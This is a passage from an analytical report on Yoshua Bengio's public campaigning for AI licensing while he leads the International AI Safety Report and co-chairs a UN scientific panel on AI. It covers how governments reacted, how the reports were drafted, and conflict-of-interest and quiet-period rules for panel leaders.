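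China's delegate asked for neutrality and for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations in the same speech, apparently seeing no conflict between them. China had voted for the panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. Its state media treated the report respectfully, and China Daily quoted Bengio saying that working with Chinese experts gave him hope. But China has its own reasons to welcome the panel. It favours oversight of AI within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused major powers at the Security Council of seeking "digital hegemony" through AI. China also loses little by supporting a UN panel that Washington opposes. Its approval is therefore as poor a guide as American hostility to what governments think of campaigning chairs.

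Britain has taken the most interest in how the panel works. At the vote in February, its delegate said the panel needed trust as much as AI systems did, and urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. In June, Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methods, who besides the members had drafted the text, and how the panel would tell governments that a finding called for action without exceeding its mandate. An official worried about a chair's influence would ask these questions, but they are also sensible for any new panel. Britain had chosen Bengio to lead the Safety Report, so it was unlikely to complain about his campaigning.

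France wanted the panel to be independent of power and money, and it also told the panel's leaders not to be afraid of "sounding the warning bell". At least one government therefore saw warning people loudly as part of a co-chair's job.

### Complaints about individuals

Governments do object to individual scientists they distrust. Ukraine abstained in February because of the member Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the member had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest. In June, the European Union asked how the panel handled members who work with technology companies, and Pakistan wanted safeguards against those companies' influence.

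Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. He published the article two days after Bengio's speech to the Security Council, when a complaint about advocacy would have been topical, but it was about financial conflicts of interest.

No government official is publicly known to have cited Bengio's campaigning as a reason to distrust the Safety Report or the UN panel. The table compares the five disputes.

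| Dispute | Leader's advocacy | Findings | International governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Watson, 2001–02 | Possible; the lobbyist's memo attacked his politics | Probable | Probable; Bush had rejected Kyoto |
| Governments and Pachauri, 2010 | A secondary complaint | The main complaint, because of the glacier error | Minor |
| Britain and Nutt, 2009 | The stated reason | Ministers had already rejected the council's advice | Not relevant |
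| United States and the Safety Report, 2026 | Possible; no official has said so | Possible; no official has said so | Probable |
| United States and the UN panel, February 2026 | Unlikely; Bengio was not yet co-chair | Impossible; the panel had published none | The stated reason |

The absence of complaints about Bengio is weak evidence that governments accept his campaigning, because diplomats seldom criticise a guest to his face and an official who distrusts a co-chair can simply ignore his report. Most of the statements above also date from before September 2026, when Bengio first asked the Security Council for licences while holding the UN post. Governments tolerated Pachauri's opinions for years and even re-elected him, but when the glacier error came to light, critics used those opinions against him as well. A serious mistake in one of the UN panel's reports could expose Bengio to the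 same criticism.

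## How far a chair can shape a report, and the rules that limit it

Critics could make a stronger case from such a mistake if they could trace it to Bengio's opinions. Whether his opinions could have got into a report depends on who chose its subject and writers, who could object to the drafts, and who decided the final text. Bengio had much more power over these things as chair of the Safety Report than he has as co-chair of the UN panel.

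### What the chair of the Safety Report controlled

Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on Bengio's overlapping public roles, that Bengio as chair had authority over the report's scope and over the choice of its writers and senior advisers. These powers probably matter more than the power to edit sentences. A chair who decides that a report will cover loss of control, and picks specialists in the subject to write about it, is likely to get a long and serious chapter without editing the text.

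Governments had less say. Their nominees to the report's advisory panel could comment on drafts but not control them. Some nominees were researchers and others were officials. For the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of the Safety Report, Brazil's nominee came from the University of São Paulo and the EU's from the European Commission's digital department. Outside reviewers also commented on drafts, and for the January 2025 edition they included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report covers.

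The people best placed to restrain Bengio were therefore colleagues he had chosen, but not all of them shared his fears. One senior adviser, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, regards AI as a normal technology that will change society slowly. The January 2025 edition also described a wide split among experts over loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A chair who wanted readers to share his alarm could have played down the first group.

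The 2024 interim report includes, at the end, one adviser's objection that some of its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The adviser evidently thought the report leaned towards alarm, and Bengio let it include that criticism.

Some of the writers may have found it harder to criticise Bengio because he founded the institute that paid them. In April 2025 British officials announced that the institute, Mila, would receive a £720,000 contract that nobody else could bid for. By Kahl's account, Mila could hire the staff who did the report's research and writing under Bengio's direction. This was practical, and most chairs would want staff they could direct. But a junior writer at Mila who thought a chapter too alarming or too cautious would have had to say so to the institute's founder.

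### How the UN panel wrote its report

Bengio did not choose his colleagues on the UN panel. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office had reviewed the candidates. After that review, he sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names for the 40 seats.

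The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The UN had published its criteria, which included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. But it accepted only about 1.5% of applicants, so the reviewers could probably have chosen many other panels that met the same criteria. None of the criteria concerned candidates' views on the dangers of AI or on regulating it.

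The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires one co-chair to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and allows the panel to elect up to three vice-chairs.

Bengio described the drafting to diplomats in the June briefing recorded by UN Transcripts. The whole panel chose seven themes, and members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. A volunteer ran each group's schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Members could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. After the panel met in Madrid in April, a smaller editorial group began meeting weekly to make urgent decisions about the text. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any other member could attend.

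A co-chair formally has one voice among 40, but Bengio may have more influence because he and Ressa ran more than 60 online meetings in about three months, and tired people near a deadline often defer to whoever is running the meeting. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, and Mila says several members of its own community also contributed. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after this report, so any objections to Bengio's views had to come mainly from people already involved in the report.

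The table compares these arrangements with the IPCC's.

| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The chair | The General Assembly sets limits and the members choose themes | Governments, with advice from experts |
| Who picks the writers | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The IPCC's scientific leaders, mostly from governments' nominees |
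| Who comments on drafts | Government nominees and outside reviewers | Other members | Outside experts, then governments |
| Who has the last word | The writers, under the chair | The members, by broad consensus | Scientists on the chapters, governments on the summary |
| How readers learn of dissent | The writers describe disagreements among experts | A general disclaimer | Authors describe differing views in the chapters |

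Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which limits its chair but also lets governments weaken the findings. UN member states argued over whether governments should have a similar but weaker role in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it, and they largely prevailed.

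The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed something in between, an advisory council that could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. The report would also have noted dissenting opinions. The council could have restrained an overconfident chair, but a large enough coalition could also have removed an accurate finding it disliked. By keeping governments out, the UN made the panel more independent but left fewer people who could overrule its leaders.

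### Is the report a floor?

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which implies that the panel left out the more alarming opinions. She told both diplomats and reporters that the need to agree had pushed the members "toward the center".

But the centre of a range of opinions is above its minimum. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The middle estimate is 10%, but the highest lower limit they would all accept is 2%. If they published "at least 2%", four of them would put the risk above the published figure, and Ressa would be right to call it a floor.

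The same rule also removes reassuring claims. All five experts accept that the chance is at most 40%, but the one who thinks it is 2% cannot get the others to write that it is below 5%. A unanimous report would therefore give a range of 2% to 40%. If two-thirds of the experts were enough, four of the five would have to agree, and the range would narrow to between 5% and 20%. That would be more useful to a minister, but it would overrule the experts with the lowest and highest estimates.

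The panel did not require strict unanimity. Its disclaimer in the United Nations report allows for disagreement on individual points, so some sentences may go further than some members would. Ressa told diplomats that any member could record that they couldn't support a particular wording, and that "dissent stays visible". Members may have seen the dissent while drafting, but readers of the published report cannot tell whether the dissenters thought a sentence too alarming or too mild.

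As her remark also shows, the drafting rules do not limit what the co-chairs emphasise when they present the report. At the July press conference, Ressa offered reporters three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power over it is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. She had mentioned AI's benefits a moment earlier, but not in the headlines. In June, many of the diplomats asked about money, training and access to technology. Bengio spent most of his closing answers on AI that acts autonomously, AI that designs its own successors, and cyberattacks, which Russia, Indonesia and others had asked about. Ressa covered languages, farming and children. Still, a diplomat who listened to Bengio and never read the report would probably have thought it more concerned with loss of control than it is.

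### Which way the reports lean

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, object that the UN report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers the everyday harms of existing systems more thinly. These priorities match the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. The researchers complain that the panel never explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether it judged some dangers more important or had more people who study them. They do not question anyone's integrity.

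One citation supports their suspicion. The panel states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are still underdeveloped, citing a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could kill everyone. The statement may well be true, but an 11-year-old paper is poor evidence about methods in 2026. Outside reviewers might have asked for a newer source.

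Other parts of the report suggest that Bengio did not dominate the panel. He told diplomats in June that the report covered AI's ability to improve itself only "very briefly", and that the subject deserved more space. A chair who could steer the text would presumably have provided it. The panel also lists the risk that AI will help people cause pandemics among the gaps in the evidence, calling its actual extent poorly understood. It gives a full page to open-source AI, which anyone may download and adapt, and calls it a critical pillar of modern technology. On the same page, the panel warns that developers cannot take back a powerful model once they have released it. But someone arguing for strict licences would be unlikely to devote so much space to the merits of the models for which licences would be hardest to enforce.

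Some of the report's alarm may come from AI companies. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on three documents for its claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model. Anthropic wrote two of them, and the third is a blog post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's security project. Tucker and colleagues similarly complain that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Companies have mixed motives for calling a model dangerous, because it also makes the model sound impressive. Salvaggio even describes warnings about existential risk as free advertising for the industry. A chair who had never campaigned would have had the same trouble finding independent data.

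Bengio's earlier work also reached the UN report more directly. At the end of the June briefing, Ressa told diplomats that the Safety Report had been an important source and that the panel had "relied upon" its synthesis of the impacts and risks of AI. The UN panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that current ways of governing AI are insufficient. If Bengio's choices of scope and writers affected the Safety Report, they could also affect the UN report without his saying anything in a meeting. The panel could hardly have ignored a review by more than 100 experts, but an official who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions.

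Measuring Bengio's influence would require the drafts. The IPCC publishes its drafts with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so historians can see who asked for which change. If the UN panel did the same, a critic could check whether warnings grew stronger after a co-chair commented. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submitted, and its responses to feedback. The panel's forty members might argue less freely if they knew outsiders would read every exchange, but the panel could publish the comments and name only the co-chairs.

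### Rules about money

Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money and jobs. In a June 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The UN now says that members must disclose any such interests that could create a conflict. According to Kahl, officials assessed these disclosures before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member takes no part in a decision that affects their interests.

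Readers cannot check any of this, because the panel has not published the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. When the European Union asked in June how the panel managed conflicts in practice, Ressa said that its membership is balanced, that members serve in a personal capacity, that they draft collectively, and that the panel is in contact with every region. All of these may help, but she did not mention declarations or recusal.

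The question is somewhat urgent because of the panel's ties to companies and donors. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. In September, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper investigated the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

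An acknowledged conflict does not show that money changed a finding, and it is hard to predict which way it would bias one. Someone with a stake in OpenAI might want light rules, or might prefer strict ones that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. But the panel assesses these companies' products, so whether or not Bengio campaigns, it should say who has the conflicts and what it has done about them.

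### Bengio's British roles

Kahl's essay, published in November 2026, is the most detailed public account of Bengio's interests. Besides chairing the Safety Report, Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project in July 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute runs this programme, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists and was funding 60 research projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero.

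A member of the House of Lords asked in October 2026 what the advisory board did, what interests its members had declared, which of them had stepped aside from decisions, and how much LawZero had received. The government replied that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board had no role in choosing projects. It did not answer the questions about declarations and recusals, though Kahl points out that both may still have taken place.

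Keeping the board out of individual grants removes the most obvious problem, since Bengio could not vote money to his own organisation. But a board that guides a programme's direction can still favour certain kinds of research before anyone applies. The government announced the board on the day it published the first call for proposals, so its members could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted them earlier, and nobody has said publicly whether that happened.

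The Mila contract raised a similar question. British law required officials to assess conflicts of interest before awarding it, and a minister confirmed that they had. The government has not published the assessment, so the public does not know whether officials considered Bengio's other roles. The two awards, worth up to about £1.42 million together, went to organisations that Bengio founded, and the LawZero grant covers staff costs and overheads. Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions and making no allegation against Bengio.

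The AI Security Institute housed the secretariat for the second edition of the Safety Report, and by the month that edition came out, the institute's programme was also funding research by the report's chair, Bengio. The report covers techniques for managing AI risks, which his organisation, LawZero, also works on. He could have been tempted to present such techniques as more promising, or more urgently in need of money, than they are. There is no evidence that he did. A careful institution would have asked him to leave the final wording on LawZero's line of research to a colleague, and would have told readers about this arrangement.

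Kahl wants each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving him, and not to assume that somebody else has checked. He does not expect Britain to supervise appointments made by Canada, the EU or the UN, all of which Bengio also advises.

### Rules about opinions

The IPCC's rules would class Bengio's support for licensing as a bias, not a conflict of interest. He gains no money from it directly, his position is public, and he would presumably still hold it if LawZero closed. The UN's phrase "personal interests" could perhaps cover a campaign, but declaring his support on a form would give governments no new information, since he has already told the Security Council about it.

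The two kinds of interest overlap in one respect. If governments made companies prove that their systems were safe, companies and funders would probably want more research on how to prove it, and LawZero could expect more support. Germany also helps pay for both LawZero and the UN panel. These facts are good reasons to publish Bengio's declaration, though they do not make his argument for licences wrong.

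His speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 offers a test of what each rule would do.

| Rule | What would have changed |
|---|---|
| Members declare their interests | Nothing in the speech, though ambassadors could have looked up LawZero's funding if the declaration were public |
| Members withdraw from decisions that affect their interests | Nothing at the Council, since the panel was taking no decision there |
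| Members take no instructions from governments | Nothing, because Bengio was giving his own opinions |
| Leaders say in what capacity they are speaking | One extra sentence |
| Leaders do not speak publicly around the time of a publication | Bengio would have had to decline, postpone the speech or limit it to the panel's findings |
| Leaders do not campaign on the panel's subject | The account of the AI agents would have stayed, and the calls for licences and insurance would have gone |
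| Co-chairs hold different views on regulation | The same speech, but another leader of the panel could have disagreed with it |

The UN already describes the first three rules, and none would have changed a word of the report. The rule about instructions, which protects scientists from governments, applies to members because they are experts on mission under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). The regulations also cover experts' conduct more generally, but the panel does not explain in its report how they apply to a co-chair who campaigns.

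Recusal would matter more in the panel's future work. The panel plans a brief on ways of governing AI and how well they work, which may have to cover licensing. Bengio could leave the final decisions on that part to others. But recusal works better for financial interests than for opinions, because few people own shares in a given company, while most experts on AI policy have an opinion about licences. If everyone with an opinion withdrew, the people who knew least about the subject would write the brief.

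The easiest change would be to require leaders to say in what capacity they are speaking. Britain has asked this of its scientific advisers since 2010. Bengio could have followed such a rule in September without dropping any of his proposals, although reporters might still have mentioned his UN title when covering them.

A quiet period would restrict Bengio more. Officials at the US Federal Reserve stop discussing monetary policy in public shortly before each decision. If the panel's leaders stopped campaigning for two weeks before and after each publication, the brief of 21 September would have kept him from campaigning until 5 October. He could not have asked the Council for licences, but he could still have published his essay of 8 October urging staff to leave AI companies. But the panel can issue briefs whenever it likes, and in June the European Union suggested nine subjects. Nine briefs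 a year, with four quiet weeks each, would stop the co-chairs from campaigning for up to 36 weeks.

A ban on campaigning would last even longer, since members serve for three years and Bengio's term runs until February 2029. The panel could apply the ban only to its co-chairs, and Bengio could then campaign again if he gave up the chair and stayed on as a member. The InterAcademy Council gave similar advice to the IPCC's leaders, and the ban is a reasonable condition for the most visible post on a panel whose findings many governments have to trust. But someone who thinks the next three years will decide whether people keep control of AI would probably turn the post down, and the panel might then lose the co-chair who knows most about the danger.

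Choosing co-chairs who disagree would let both keep speaking publicly about policy. The General Assembly already requires them to come from different kinds of country, but it has no rule about their opinions. A co-chair who thought that early regulation could do more harm than good would doubt different claims in the drafts than Bengio would, and reporters could interview that co-chair as well. Their campaigning might balance out in the public's mind, or the two might simply quarrel. The panel could try this before its next election by giving a vice-chair's post to somebody with different views.

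### Who writes the rules

The panel could adopt any of these rules, because governments left nearly all of its procedures undecided. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on a fuller set of procedures and passed a vague resolution instead. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write the rules and apply them, whereas at the IPCC member governments write the rules and a smaller group of leaders applies them.

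Bengio and Ressa, who both campaign, will therefore help to decide whether co-chairs may do so. They may decide it fairly, but a member with a financial interest would have to withdraw from this kind of decision, and it would be sensible for the other 38 members to vote without them. Those members could also ask an outside body for a draft. The IPCC sought outside help after the glacier error, when it asked the InterAcademy Council to review its procedures, and the UN panel could do so before it makes a serious mistake. Oweke thinks the panel's authority will depend on what it decides before its first annual report, which is due before governments meet in New York in May 2027.
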